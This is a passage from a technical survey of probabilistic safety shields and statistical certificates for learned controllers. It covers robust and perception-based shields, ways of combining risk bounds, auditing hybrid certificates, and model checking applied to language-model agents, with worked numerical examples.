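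The safety proof is short. Every unsafe state has a worst-case risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. The budget starts at p and never rises on average, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed p.

The two-room model, with its permitted risk of 50%, shows what this adds. Before the coin toss, the agent might declare a budget of 100% for room A and 0% for room B. It may then use the fatal exit in A but not in B. It could also do the reverse, or declare 50% for both rooms and choose between the exits at random.

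Because the agent commits to a budget for each room before the toss, the conflict that Heck and colleagues found between safety and permissiveness disappears. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove that every policy their shield permits is safe, and that for every safe policy, some permitted policy earns nearly as much reward. However, the agent has to declare budgets as well as actions, so this shield can't simply be added to an existing controller.

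Uncertainty about the probabilities restricts what the agent may do. Suppose the data show only that the coin leads to room A between 40% and 60% of the time. Declaring 100% for room A could now mean a 60% risk, which is over the 50% limit. If the agent declares nothing for room B, it can declare at most 83% for A, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. It may then use the fatal exit in room A with a probability of up to 83%. More data would narrow the interval and bring this maximum closer to 100%.

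Budgets also permit random choices that ordinary shields rule out. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best safe policy takes a costly action half the time, while a classical shield would always block it. The method needs no model because it learns to predict future costs from experience. But its guarantee includes the largest error in those predictions, so it can serve as a certificate only with a separate bound on that error.

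The robust shield's software simplifies the theory by spreading any spare budget evenly over the possible next states. In the two-room model it always gives 50% to each room, so it never permits the policy that uses the fatal exit only in A. The safety proof still holds for this version, but the result that the shield permits nearly every safe policy does not.

If the agent's choice doesn't fit the budget, the software uses a stored choice that does. The agent therefore always has a permitted choice, provided that a shield exists. No shield exists if the intervals are so wide that the worst-case risk in the starting state exceeds p.

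### Tests of the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three simulated environments, each in two variants.

| Environment and specification | States in the shield's model | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: limited use of the fast setting | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming: keep a danger level below its limit | 2,222 | 50% |
| Grid with bombs: never touch a bomb | 225 | 50% |
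| Grid with bombs: reach a medic within ten steps of touching one | 4,950 | 1% |
| Pac-Man: avoid the ghost | 4,624 | 5% |
| Pac-Man whose moves sometimes slip: avoid the ghost | 4,624 | 50% |

They took up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the confidence at 95%. They built one robust shield from the known graph and another from a known p_min. For comparison, they built a shield from the true probabilities and another from point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact.

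The shields built on point estimates often broke the specification when sample sizes were small or moderate, although the agents using them earned high rewards. For example, if an action fails 5% of the time, 20 samples have a 36% chance of containing no failure, in which case the shield treats the action as perfectly safe. Training makes the problem worse, because an agent that maximises reward will tend to find high-reward actions whose danger the samples missed.

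Both kinds of robust shield kept the measured safety above the required level in every environment. With few samples, the shields were very restrictive, and for the slippery Pac-Man the smallest samples produced no shield. As the number of samples increased, the rewards approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

There are too few measurements to confirm the stricter specifications. Each evaluation used 15 episodes. Even if none failed, that would rule out only failure rates above 18%, with 95% confidence, which is enough when the permitted risk is 50%. Pooling the three training runs behind each average gives 45 episodes, which would rule out failure rates above 6.4% if none failed. Confirming the 5% limit for Pac-Man takes 59 episodes without a failure, and confirming the 1% limit for the medic task takes 299.

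It is easier to detect that a shield breaks a limit than to confirm that it stays within one. If the true failure rate were 5%, four or more failures in 15 episodes would occur only about 0.5% of the time. The tests are therefore better at exposing the faults of point estimates than at confirming that the robust shields are safe. The main evidence for the robust shields' safety is the theorem.

### Collecting the samples

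Trying every action in every state means trying the dangerous ones too. The taxiing robot would have to turn left 10,000 times from the far-left band while already turned left, and it would fail almost every time. In the grid with bombs, taking 20,000 samples for each of 225 states and 5 actions requires 22.5 million steps. Sampling like this is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot on a taxiway.

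Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use recordings of an existing policy instead. They assume the graph is known and calculate the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but loose for rare events. In the 100-state example, its upper bound on the probability of an unseen transition would be 2.7% instead of 0.14%. The recordings also contain few samples of actions that the old policy avoided, so the intervals for those actions stay wide. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented training from producing unsafe policies. It also improved performance, particularly when there was little data.

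Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that collecting all the data before building a shield leaves the agent unprotected during collection. Their shield is active from the start of training, and they recompute it as the agent gathers data. They too assume a known graph.

Estimating the dynamics while the shield is in use creates a conflict between safety and learning. Suppose the data show that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the agent never collects the samples that might show the action is safe. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and permits the action, which yields more data but gives up the guarantee. Recomputing the shield also means checking the data repeatedly, so the risk intervals need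 a correction, such as a confidence sequence, if the stated confidence is to cover every version of the shield.

The shields in these two methods compare the risk from the current state onwards with a fixed limit. They have no violation budget to track the risk the agent has already taken, so, like the δ-shield, they don't bound the risk of a whole run.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles machines with continuous states by replacing the table of intervals with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The learned controller may act only if a backup controller could very probably still return the machine to a known safe region within a set number of steps. The engineer must supply the backup controller and prove that it can keep the machine in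 that region, which already requires some knowledge of the dynamics. The method also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, as do the methods for filling gaps between samples.

### A shield for uncertain images

The robust shield still requires the current state as input. Scarbro and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the engineer knows the dynamics but a neural network must estimate the robot's state from a camera image. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single estimate with a set of states that should contain the true one with probability 1−α. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

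Suppose the set contains "far left, turned left" and "far left, turned right". If the robot is turned left, only a right turn keeps it on the taxiway. If it is turned right, a right turn exceeds the heading limit. No command is safe in both states, so the shield blocks all three and the robot is stuck.

In the taxiing experiment, Scarbro and colleagues used 825 photographs for calibration and 825 others to measure how often each true state led to each predicted set. A model checker then calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. They compared their shield with an ordinary one that treats the network's single prediction as correct.

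The conformal shield generally reduced failures. At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and was more likely to finish than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the robot very often got stuck, so it finished less often. The lowest failure rates therefore came partly from runs that ended before the robot had time to fail.

The model checker treated the measured frequencies as exact, so these results are based on point estimates. The 825 test photographs cover 15 states, or about 55 per state. A predicted set that never appears in 55 photographs could still occur up to 5.3% of the time, at 95% confidence.

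### Why the calibration data don't fit

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove that, with probability at least 1−α, a permitted action leaves the robot in a state from which it can still be safe enough, but they acknowledge that they have not done so. In another case of controller-induced shift, the calibration data come from an unshielded robot that picks its actions at random, whereas the guarantee is about the states that a shielded robot visits.

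Suppose the predicted set contains the true state 99% of the time near the centreline but only 79% of the time near the edge. If 20% of the calibration photographs come from the edge, average coverage is 95%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for the worst policy the shield permits, and a policy that stays near the edge would have only 79% coverage.

They suggest recording new data with the shielded robot, recalibrating, and repeating, but leave this for future work. Even if this worked, the guarantee would cover only one action at a time and would assume perfect perception after that action. Their theorem about whole runs gives the bound 1 − (1−λ)ⁿ, but it applies only to a robot that always knows its state and never gets stuck, so it doesn't cover any of the conformal shields in the experiment.

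### Estimating errors for each true state

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate the network's error rates separately for each true state. If the network mistakes "far left" for "left" in 10% of the images taken when the robot is far left, a new controller may change how often the robot is there, but the error rate stays at 10%. So a change in how often the robot visits each state no longer invalidates the data.

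The method turns the counts into Clopper–Pearson intervals, one for each combination of true state and label. The taxiing model has 16 states, including failure, and 16 labels, so the method needs 256 intervals. The error allowance must cover all of them together. If each interval had a 5% chance of error, up to about 13 could be wrong on average, and the union bound would give no guarantee that all 256 are correct.

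A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the controller receives labels instead of the true state. The controller keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. After every action, it uses the known dynamics to predict the probability of each next state. It then multiplies each state's probability by the probability that this state would produce the observed label, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the label probabilities are known only as intervals, the controller has a set of possible beliefs instead of a single one.

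Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with two states and a robot that doesn't move. At first, the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The network then reports a label that state 1 produces 70% to 90% of the time and state 2 produces 20% to 40% of the time. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when every quantity is as unfavourable as possible:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or 53.8%.

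It is highest in the opposite case:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31, or 87.1%.

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield requires the probability of being in that state to be at least 60%. The interval shield blocks the action because the probability could be as low as 53.8%. A shield that used the midpoints of all the intervals would calculate 72.7% and permit it. If the network outputs the same label again, the range rises to between 67% and 97%, and the interval shield permits the action too. The conformal shield can't build up evidence this way because it processes each image separately.

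With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only the lowest and highest probability of each state. These limits define an envelope that contains every possible belief, along with some impossible ones. They calculate the limits by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For each action, another linear program finds the belief in the envelope for which the action is least likely to be safe.

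The shield permits an action if, even for that belief, an ordinary shield with perfect perception would allow it with probability at least t. If each such action keeps the robot in the safe set with probability at least γ when the state is known, then, with confidence 1−β,

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (tγ)ᴴ.

In all the benchmarks, the underlying shield was strict enough that γ = 1, so every test failure was due to a wrong belief about the state.

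### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times per setting with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They either drew the label probabilities at random from the intervals for each run or searched for an especially harmful set. The table gives the results for random draws. Each cell shows the share of runs that failed, then the share that got stuck, at the threshold t with the fewest failures.

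| Benchmark (states, labels) | Single belief from point estimates | Envelope | Sampled beliefs | Possible states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (16, 16) | 35.5%, 15.5% | 25.5%, 21.5% | 26.5%, 26.5% | 9%, 91% |
| Grid with obstacles (50, 3) | 16%, 52.5% | 5.5%, 80.5% | 8.5%, 86% | 1%, 99% |
| Balancing a pole (82, 82) | 1.5%, 0% | Not feasible | 0.5%, 0% | 1.5%, 0% |
| Grid with limited fuel (344, 29) | 0%, 84% | Not feasible | 0%, 100% | Not feasible |

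The last column shows an older type of shield that tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. It treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with a probability of 49%. As a result, it could permit almost no commands in the taxiing model.

The envelope failed less often than the single belief on both benchmarks where it could run. But it often got stuck, and only 14% of its runs on the obstacle grid finished safely. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose the threshold to maximise safe completions, the single belief finished 63% of taxiing runs and the envelope 53%. Whether the envelope is the better shield therefore depends on what happens to a stuck robot. When the labels nearly identify the state, as in pole balancing, the simpler shields are good enough.

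The envelope's certificate is much weaker than its test results. With a threshold of t = 95%, it guarantees only a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, probability that the taxiing robot stays safe for 20 steps, while 66% of test runs had no failure. Certifying 95% safety over 20 steps would need a threshold of about 99.7%, but the robot already got stuck in 26.5% of runs at t = 95%.

Counting failures gives a tighter bound for this one controller. With t = 90%, it failed in 51 of 200 runs, so its failure probability is at most about 31% with 95% confidence. The certificate for the same threshold gives a bound of 88%, but it covers every controller that could go behind the shield. The 31% bound is justified only if the engineer fixed the threshold in advance, but 90% was the best of nine thresholds.

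Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the 2025 conformal shield, using the photographs from the earlier experiment. Again, each shield used the setting with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Envelope | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |

With 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The new method was meant mainly to cope with a change of controller, but the comparison doesn't show which shield does this better, because the simulated perception errors followed the same model throughout.

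### Limits on size and speed

On the taxiing model, the envelope shield took 83 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 9.4 microseconds for the single belief. After every step, the envelope shield solves a separate linear program for each limit on each state's probability. It was practical with 50 states but not with 82, so it can handle only very coarse models.

The sampling version tracks 500 possible beliefs instead of a complete envelope. It ran on all four benchmarks and needed 21 milliseconds per decision on the taxiing model. However, the sample may miss the worst belief, so this version has no proof.

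The envelope instead underestimates safety because it includes impossible beliefs. On the taxiing model, its lowest estimate of an action's safety was on average about five percentage points below the lowest found by sampling. The shield may therefore have blocked some actions that were safe enough, but the engineer can't tell which.

### What the interval shields still assume

The perception shield requires the dynamics to be known exactly, and the robust shield requires the state to be known exactly. A robot with worn tyres and an unreliable camera meets neither requirement. An engineer could put intervals on both sets of probabilities, but she would have to divide β among all the intervals, and the shield would be more cautious.

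The perception shield also assumes that the error rate in each state stays the same. But each state in the model covers a range of real positions, so controller-induced shift can still occur within a single state. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time in the inner half of the far-left band and 75% of the time in the outer half. Photographs spread evenly over the band give an accuracy of 85%. If the controller keeps to the outer half, the network will be right only 75% of the time, and with many photographs the interval around 85% will be too narrow to include that rate.

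Errors in successive images must also be independent given the true state, or at least their probabilities must stay within the intervals whatever happened before. In the two-state example, the second label made the action permissible because it counted as new evidence. But if a shadow on the taxiway caused the network to mislabel the first image, it may well cause the same error a moment later. The second label then adds almost no evidence, but the calculation still counts it as independent.

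Scarbro and Mangal present the intervals as a defence against changes in the error rates after deployment, but the width of an interval reflects only how many images the engineer collected. Suppose the network makes one kind of error in 5% of images of a state, and rain raises this to 15%. With 100 images of that state, the interval in the taxiing model extends to 18% and happens to include the new rate. With 10,000 images it extends only to 5.9%, so the larger data set makes the shield less robust to rain. To cover rain, the engineer needs to collect images in the rain or widen the interval beyond what sampling error requires.

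## Adding up the risk when certificates are combined

A hybrid certificate can be stronger or weaker than its parts, depending on how they are connected. In a chain, the proof uses the statistical bound as a premise, so a false assumption in either part can make the whole certificate false. In a backup arrangement, a second mechanism acts when the first fails, and the machine stays safe as long as one of them works.

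The robust shield and the interval perception shield are both chains. A chain relies on more assumptions than either of its parts, but it supports a claim that neither part could support alone. For example, the interval perception shield's certificate covers every controller behind the shield and allows for camera errors.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a warehouse robot must not hit the shelves, and a neural network labels its position from camera images. An engineer measures how often the wheels slip, builds a shield from the resulting intervals, and proves that if every label is correct, a trip fails with probability at most 1%. In separate tests, she shows that the network gives a wrong label in at most 5% of trips. The slip intervals and the bound on wrong labels each have 99% confidence.

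Every failed trip either contains a wrong label or doesn't. Trips with a wrong label make up at most 5% of the total, and failed trips without one make up at most 1%, so

P(failure) ≤ 5% + 1% = 6%.

This bound can be false only if at least one of the two data sets was misleading. Each is misleading with probability at most 1%, so the 6% bound holds with at least 98% confidence. If the engineer had known the slip probabilities exactly, only the label tests could have been misleading, and the 6% bound would hold with at least 99% confidence.

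The proof assumes perfect labels, but its 1% limit can also cover a real robot's failures on trips with no wrong label. The argument compares the real robot with an imaginary one that always knows its position and whose wheels slip at the same moments. If the controller acts only on the labels, the two robots behave identically until the first wrong label. So whenever the real robot fails without a wrong label, the imaginary one fails too, and the proof limits that to 1% of trips. This holds even if slips and wrong labels tend to occur together.

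Both figures must refer to the same unit, such as one trip. If the network were wrong in 5% of images and each trip used 30 images, the sum for one trip would be 150%, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 100%. The label tests must also use the shielded robot, because a different controller could change the distribution of images the network sees.

A conformal guarantee with only marginal coverage has no confidence level. If the 5% is an average over calibration sets, the engineer can add the 1% chance of misleading slip data to the other risks. The total is then 5% + 1% + 1% = 7%, which is also only an average over the data sets she might have collected.

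### Published composition rules

The modular rule that Calafiore published in March 2026 extends this sum to any number of certificates. If certificate k bounds its risk by εₖ with confidence 1−βₖ, all of them hold together with

risk at most Σ εₖ, and confidence at least 1 − Σ βₖ.

The certificates don't have to be independent, and they may all use the same calibration data. In the equal-risk version of Calafiore's four-step prediction example, where the total risk is 22%, the margins for the first two steps each hold with 99.1% confidence. The margins for the last two steps are calculated with one more large error left out, so each holds with 96.4% confidence. The shortfalls from 100% add up to 9%, so the confidence that all four margins hold is 91%.

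Calafiore also gives a tighter rule that multiplies the probabilities of success. It would reduce the total risk in this example from 22% to 20.3%, but it requires the errors at different steps to be independent, and successive prediction errors rarely are. For the warehouse robot, multiplying would reduce the total only from 6% to 5.95%, so adding the risks, which doesn't require independence, gives a bound that is almost as tight.

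*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sum to whole systems. The tool divides a system into components and gives each one a contract that states what the component guarantees and under what conditions. The evidence for a contract can be a computer-checked proof, a set of simulations or an assumption that the user enters. The tool adds the risks and multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption hardly matters for two pieces with 99.9% confidence each, because multiplying gives 99.8001% and Calafiore's rule gives 99.8%.

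One of their examples is an emergency braking system that takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenes. The tool counts those scenes as passed without simulating them and uses all its testing time on the rest.

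After eight hours of testing, the tool certified that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. For a drone flying along a wall, the proofs covered 53% of scenes, and the bound on failure fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. The time saved roughly explains this improvement, since skipping 53% of scenes lets the tool get through about twice as many. In the braking example, skipping 35% should make testing only about one and a half times as fast, yet the tool did better in 15 minutes than the baseline did in eight hours. Most of that gain must come from something else, presumably that the combined contract is easier to satisfy than the one the baseline tests.

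So a chain can do better than plain testing when a proof removes part of what has to be tested. But the braking certificate then depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the study assumes. The study also assumes that the brakes work as specified with probability 99%. If the real figure were 95%, the certified 94.59% would fall to 90.59%. Vin and colleagues note that their test results apply only to the simulated system.

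The rule changes slightly when statistical model checking supplies the data for a scenario problem, a combination that Chi and colleagues described in August 2026. In one example, they draw 200 parameter settings for a model of a cloud service and calculate the exact highest probability of a particular outcome for each setting. The largest is 0.856, so with 95% confidence, the probability is no higher than that for all but 5% of settings.

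Now suppose that an engineer estimates each probability by simulating a fixed controller, and that the largest of the 200 estimates is again 0.856. With 23,026 runs per setting, each estimate has at most a 1% chance of being more than one percentage point too low, by Hoeffding's inequality. A new setting can have a true probability above 0.866 only if its own estimate would be above 0.856 or more than one point too low. The bound of 0.866 therefore holds for all but at most 5% + 1% = 6% of settings, still with 95% confidence. Simulation error has raised the bound by 0.01 and the share of settings it may miss from 5% to 6%.

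This 6% is a share of settings, so the engineer has to convert it before adding it to a risk per run. If robots fail in at most 3% of runs for all but 6% of settings, a run by a robot drawn at random from the same distribution fails with probability at most 9%. The 9% bound doesn't apply to one particular robot, because its setting may be among the 6%.

Consecutive stretches of a journey are harder to combine because the second starts wherever the first ended. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) tests short scenarios separately, then uses importance sampling and kernel density estimation to predict the results of longer scenarios without simulating them. Kernel density estimation turns a sample into a smooth estimate of its underlying distribution. The predictions were accurate in the paper's experiments and saved simulation time, but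 a certificate would also need a bound on the error in the estimated distributions.

### When a backup multiplies the risks

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes backups for unmanned aircraft in which a monitor acts when it detects that the aircraft has violated a property. In one version, the simplex architecture, the monitor hands control to a trusted controller.

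A backup can remove the need for assumptions about the main controller. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a robot's guarantee comes from a certified recovery mode and lasts as long as the robot can make a certified switch to it. Only the recovery mode needs an accurate model. But this kind of backup depends on two steps, because the system has to choose the right moment to switch and the recovery mode has to work from the robot's state at that moment. The backup's failure rate must include failures at either step.

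Suppose the warehouse robot's planner would cause a collision on 5% of trips, and its emergency brake would fail to prevent a collision on 1% of trips. A collision occurs only if both fail on the same trip. If the failures are independent, the collision rate is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. If they are not, the planner might fail on every trip where the brake fails, so the collision rate could be as high as 1%, the smaller of the two failure rates.

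| Arrangement | Risk if the failures are independent | Bound without independence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: either failure is enough | 5.95% | 6% |
| Backup: both must fail | 0.05% | 1% |

Shared conditions can easily destroy independence. Suppose 2% of trips pass through a badly lit aisle, where the planner fails 60% of the time and the brake 40%. The overall rates can still be 5% and 1% if both mechanisms do better elsewhere. Yet both fail in

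2% × 60% × 40% = 0.48%

of trips because of that aisle alone, nearly ten times the 0.05% calculated from the overall rates. This is true even if the planner and brake fail independently of each other within the aisle.

The engineer can avoid the independence assumption by testing the brake only on trips where the planner has already failed. If the brake fails on 1% of those, multiplying by the planner's 5% failure rate gives the correct combined rate of 0.05%, by the definition of conditional probability. To show with 95% confidence that the brake fails on at most 1% of those trips, she needs 299 planner failures without a brake failure, which takes about 5,980 trips. Showing a failure rate of at most 0.05% for the whole robot takes 5,990 trips without a collision, so she saves almost no testing. She can save time by provoking planner failures, for instance by covering the camera, but the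 brake may work better in those cases than after natural failures.

Even without independence, a backup protects against a false certificate. If a mistake in the brake's proof invalidates its 1% bound, the robot still collides on at most 5% of trips. If the planner's certificate is false instead, the bound is 1%. This assumes that the brake never turns a safe trip into a failure, for example by stopping the robot in front of a forklift. The engineer has to add the probability of such harmful interventions to the total.

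### Causes that defeat both mechanisms

Testing both mechanisms in the same simulator can make both measured failure rates too low. If the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, the planner and the brake will both look better in tests than they are.

A shared state labeller is worse, because a single wrong label can make both mechanisms fail at once. If the network overestimates the robot's distance from a shelf by a metre, the planner may steer towards the shelf, and a brake that relies on the same label won't engage. The brake's 1% figure doesn't apply in this case if the engineer measured it with correct labels. A brake with its own laser scanner doesn't depend on the label, although dust might affect both the scanner and the camera.

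The tests and the two mechanisms share a specification, so an omission in it affects all three. If it prohibits only contact with shelves, both mechanisms will allow the robot to drop its load on someone's foot, and the tests will count that trip as safe.

### A deadline for recovery

A backup that acts too early can prevent a recovery that would have succeeded. Shojaei (*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, 2026) examines this problem in a simulated spacecraft. Its learned controller infers from the spacecraft's behaviour which actuators are faulty, such as one pushing in the wrong direction, and adjusts to them. A runtime shield enforces nine temporal-logic rules, and the model checker Kind 2 verified that the shield's predictor is sound. But if the shield puts the spacecraft into a safe-hold mode and keeps it there, it can suppress a controller that is able to recover.

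Shojaei's remedy combines a recovery deadline, set by split conformal prediction, with a shield that accounts for the controller's adaptation before engaging. Suppose an engineer records how long the controller takes to recover from each of 99 simulated faults, counting a failure to recover as an infinite time, and uses the 95th shortest time as the deadline. By the rank argument, the controller has at most a 5% chance of missing the deadline on the next fault. The shield waits until the deadline before taking over.

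This 5% limits how often the shield has to take over, but not the probability of losing the spacecraft. Limiting that probability requires safe-hold to still work after the wait. If a proof that it works covers every state the spacecraft can reach before the deadline, the shield is a true backup, and a badly calibrated deadline affects only how often the shield interrupts the controller. If the engineer instead argues that waiting is safe because 95% of faults clear up in time, the arrangement is a chain, because the deadline is now a premise of the safety argument.

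In Shojaei's tests, the learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of those that changed its strength, when the faults were within the range used in training. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the changes in strength. With the deadline, the learned controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which it did not recover. This is good evidence that waiting preserves autonomy. Certifying the shield's reliability would require knowing how many faults the controller failed to recover from. If there were 60, for example, and the shield caught them all, its miss rate would be at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence.

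Beyond the training range, even a retrained controller recovered from only 57% to 67% of faults. The shield would have to handle the other 33% to 43%, compared with about one in twenty within the range. The deadline's 5% would no longer apply, because the new faults would not be exchangeable with those used for calibration. If safe-hold needs the same actuators as the controller, one fault might also disable both.

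### Auditing a hybrid certificate

A reviewer can check a hybrid certificate in four steps:

1. List every premise, including the specification, the horizon and the conditions of each theorem.
2. Mark each premise as proved, measured or assumed.
3. Find the premises that support more than one part of the argument.
4. Recompute the total risk and confidence for the whole mission.

For the warehouse robot's chain, the first three steps might produce this table.

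| Premise | Status | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| With correct labels, at most 1% of trips fail | Proved, if the slip intervals and the model are right | The total |
| The intervals contain the true slip probabilities | Measured, 99% confidence | The proof |
| The model includes every possible next state | Assumed | The proof |
| At most 5% of trips contain a wrong label | Measured, 99% confidence | The total |
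| The simulator matches the warehouse | Assumed | Both measurements |
| Only contact with a shelf counts as failure | Assumed | The proof and both measurements |

A premise should count as proved only if someone, or preferably a program, has checked the proof. For the drone example, Vin and colleagues had an AI coding tool write the proofs, which took a few minutes. They didn't have to trust the tool, because their software generated the theorem statements from the contracts and the proof assistant Lean checked every proof. Their software also automates much of the first two steps by printing a tree that shows which proofs, tests and assumptions support the final figure.

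For each assumed premise, the reviewer should ask what would happen to the total if that premise were false. In a chain, one false assumption invalidates the bound, whether or not several parts share it. Sharing matters more in a backup arrangement. If both mechanisms depend on the same simulator or labeller, the reviewer should replace the product of their failure rates with the smaller rate, which itself holds only if the shared premise is true.

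The last step often changes the result most. The robot's certificate covers one trip, but a shift may consist of 20. Adding 6% for each trip gives 120%, which is not a useful bound. If the trips are independent, the bound for the shift is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%. The confidence stays at 98% because the same two data sets support all 20 trips. It would fall if the engineer recalibrated and issued a new certificate after each trip.

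To bring the risk for the whole shift down to 6%, she needs a bound of 0.3% per trip, which she might divide into 0.25% for wrong labels and 0.05% for the proof. The label tests then require 1,840 error-free trips instead of 90. More data may not bring the proof's share down to 0.05%, because no shield can make the robot that safe if its wheels slip too often.

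## Applying certificates to general-purpose AI agents

The taxiing robot has three commands, and its failure condition can be stated in one sentence. An agent built on a large language model can write programs, send email and operate a web browser. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and the surrounding software carries out the commands in the text. Nobody can list all the states such an agent might reach, and its users decide from day to day what it works on. Both ways of obtaining a certificate could still work in principle, but their assumptions are much harder to meet.

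### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., May 2024) proposes a model-based approach for advanced AI. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In the taxiing robot's shield, these parts are an MDP, limits on position and heading, and a model checker.

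The proposal grades each part by how much assurance it gives. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators and probabilistic models that experts have audited, to models proven faithful to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests, through bounds on the probability of failure, to full proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone are enough. A self-driving car may cover a million miles in testing, but other drivers will adapt to such cars, so those miles will no longer represent the traffic the car meets.

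Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that a world model can be limited to what matters for the task and can treat the rest as uncertain. But allowing for uncertainty weakens the safety guarantee. For the robust shield with 100 states, the allowance for unseen jumps to failure came to 76% over 1,000 steps. A general-purpose agent may take thousands of steps, through far more states than anyone could sample.

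Another objection is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. A developer can begin with narrow specifications, such as a ban on contacting certain computers, but the certificate then doesn't cover any other kind of damage. The third objection is that proofs about such large systems are infeasible. This objection has weakened the most since 2024. A verifier can check what an AI produces without analysing the network that produced it, and AI tools now write some of the proofs, as one did for the drone flying along a wall.

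The world model is still the main obstacle. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that existing methods either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. Delgrange proposes a research agenda in which a language model would write a candidate world model as a program, and a model checker would test it against the specification and return any counterexamples for revision. One example is a warehouse robot that discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The model checker can't do this from the program alone, because a program that omits forklifts may still satisfy the specification. The verifier also needs a statistical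 measure of how well the data cover the route.

### Model checking a language model

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies model checking to the language model itself. Its main test case is a small network that takes six features of a machine part as input and generates the sequence of operations for making the part. The network has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and only 7,840 different parts are possible.

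For each part, the method builds a tree of the texts that the network might write. A token with a probability of at least 0.5% gets its own branch. The probability of all rarer tokens goes into a bin, as does the probability of any branch that falls below 1 in 10,000 in total. A model checker then adds up the probability of the branches that end in a valid plan. The true probability of a valid plan is at least this total, and at most this total plus the probability in the bin.

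For a network trained on 70% of the parts, the average interval was 0.974 to 1.000. A network trained on only 15% got every plan in the test set right, yet 9.3% of its probability was in the bin. The accuracy test did not detect this because it always used the most probable token, whereas a deployed model may sample tokens at random.

The size of the bin matters most for safety. Manufacturing convention requires a shaping operation first and finishing operations last. Spieker and colleagues analysed 37,554 trees from eight versions of the network. In versions trained on at least 10% of the parts, no branch outside the bin broke this rule. Branches in the bin could still break it, so for the version trained on 70% of the parts, the certificate does not rule out violations in up to 2.6% of plans on average.

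Spieker and colleagues also tried a network with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas. Each of the 200 prompts took about nine minutes to analyse, with texts limited to 20 tokens. For 110 prompts, the method found no chemically valid molecule. The prompts were not a random sample, so the researchers claim nothing about other prompts.

Longer texts make the interval wider. Suppose 0.1% of the remaining probability goes into the bin at each token. After 20 tokens the bin holds 2%, but after 1,000 tokens it holds 63%, and the interval is too wide to be useful. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens. They also read web pages and program output, so the tree would need a branch for everything they might read, with a probability for each.

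### Model checking what a language model writes

A developer can also leave the language model uncertified and check only what it produces. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) asked two language models to write every weight of a small neural network that controls a simulated machine. The model checker Storm then calculated the probability that the network meets the specification, which exposes any mistake the language model made.

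In all 18 runs of the main experiment, across three environments, the network achieved the highest success probability possible for any policy. Six further runs used one of these environments, a grid on which a taxi collects and delivers passengers. The specification required the taxi to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. All six runs produced a network that meets this specification with probability 1.

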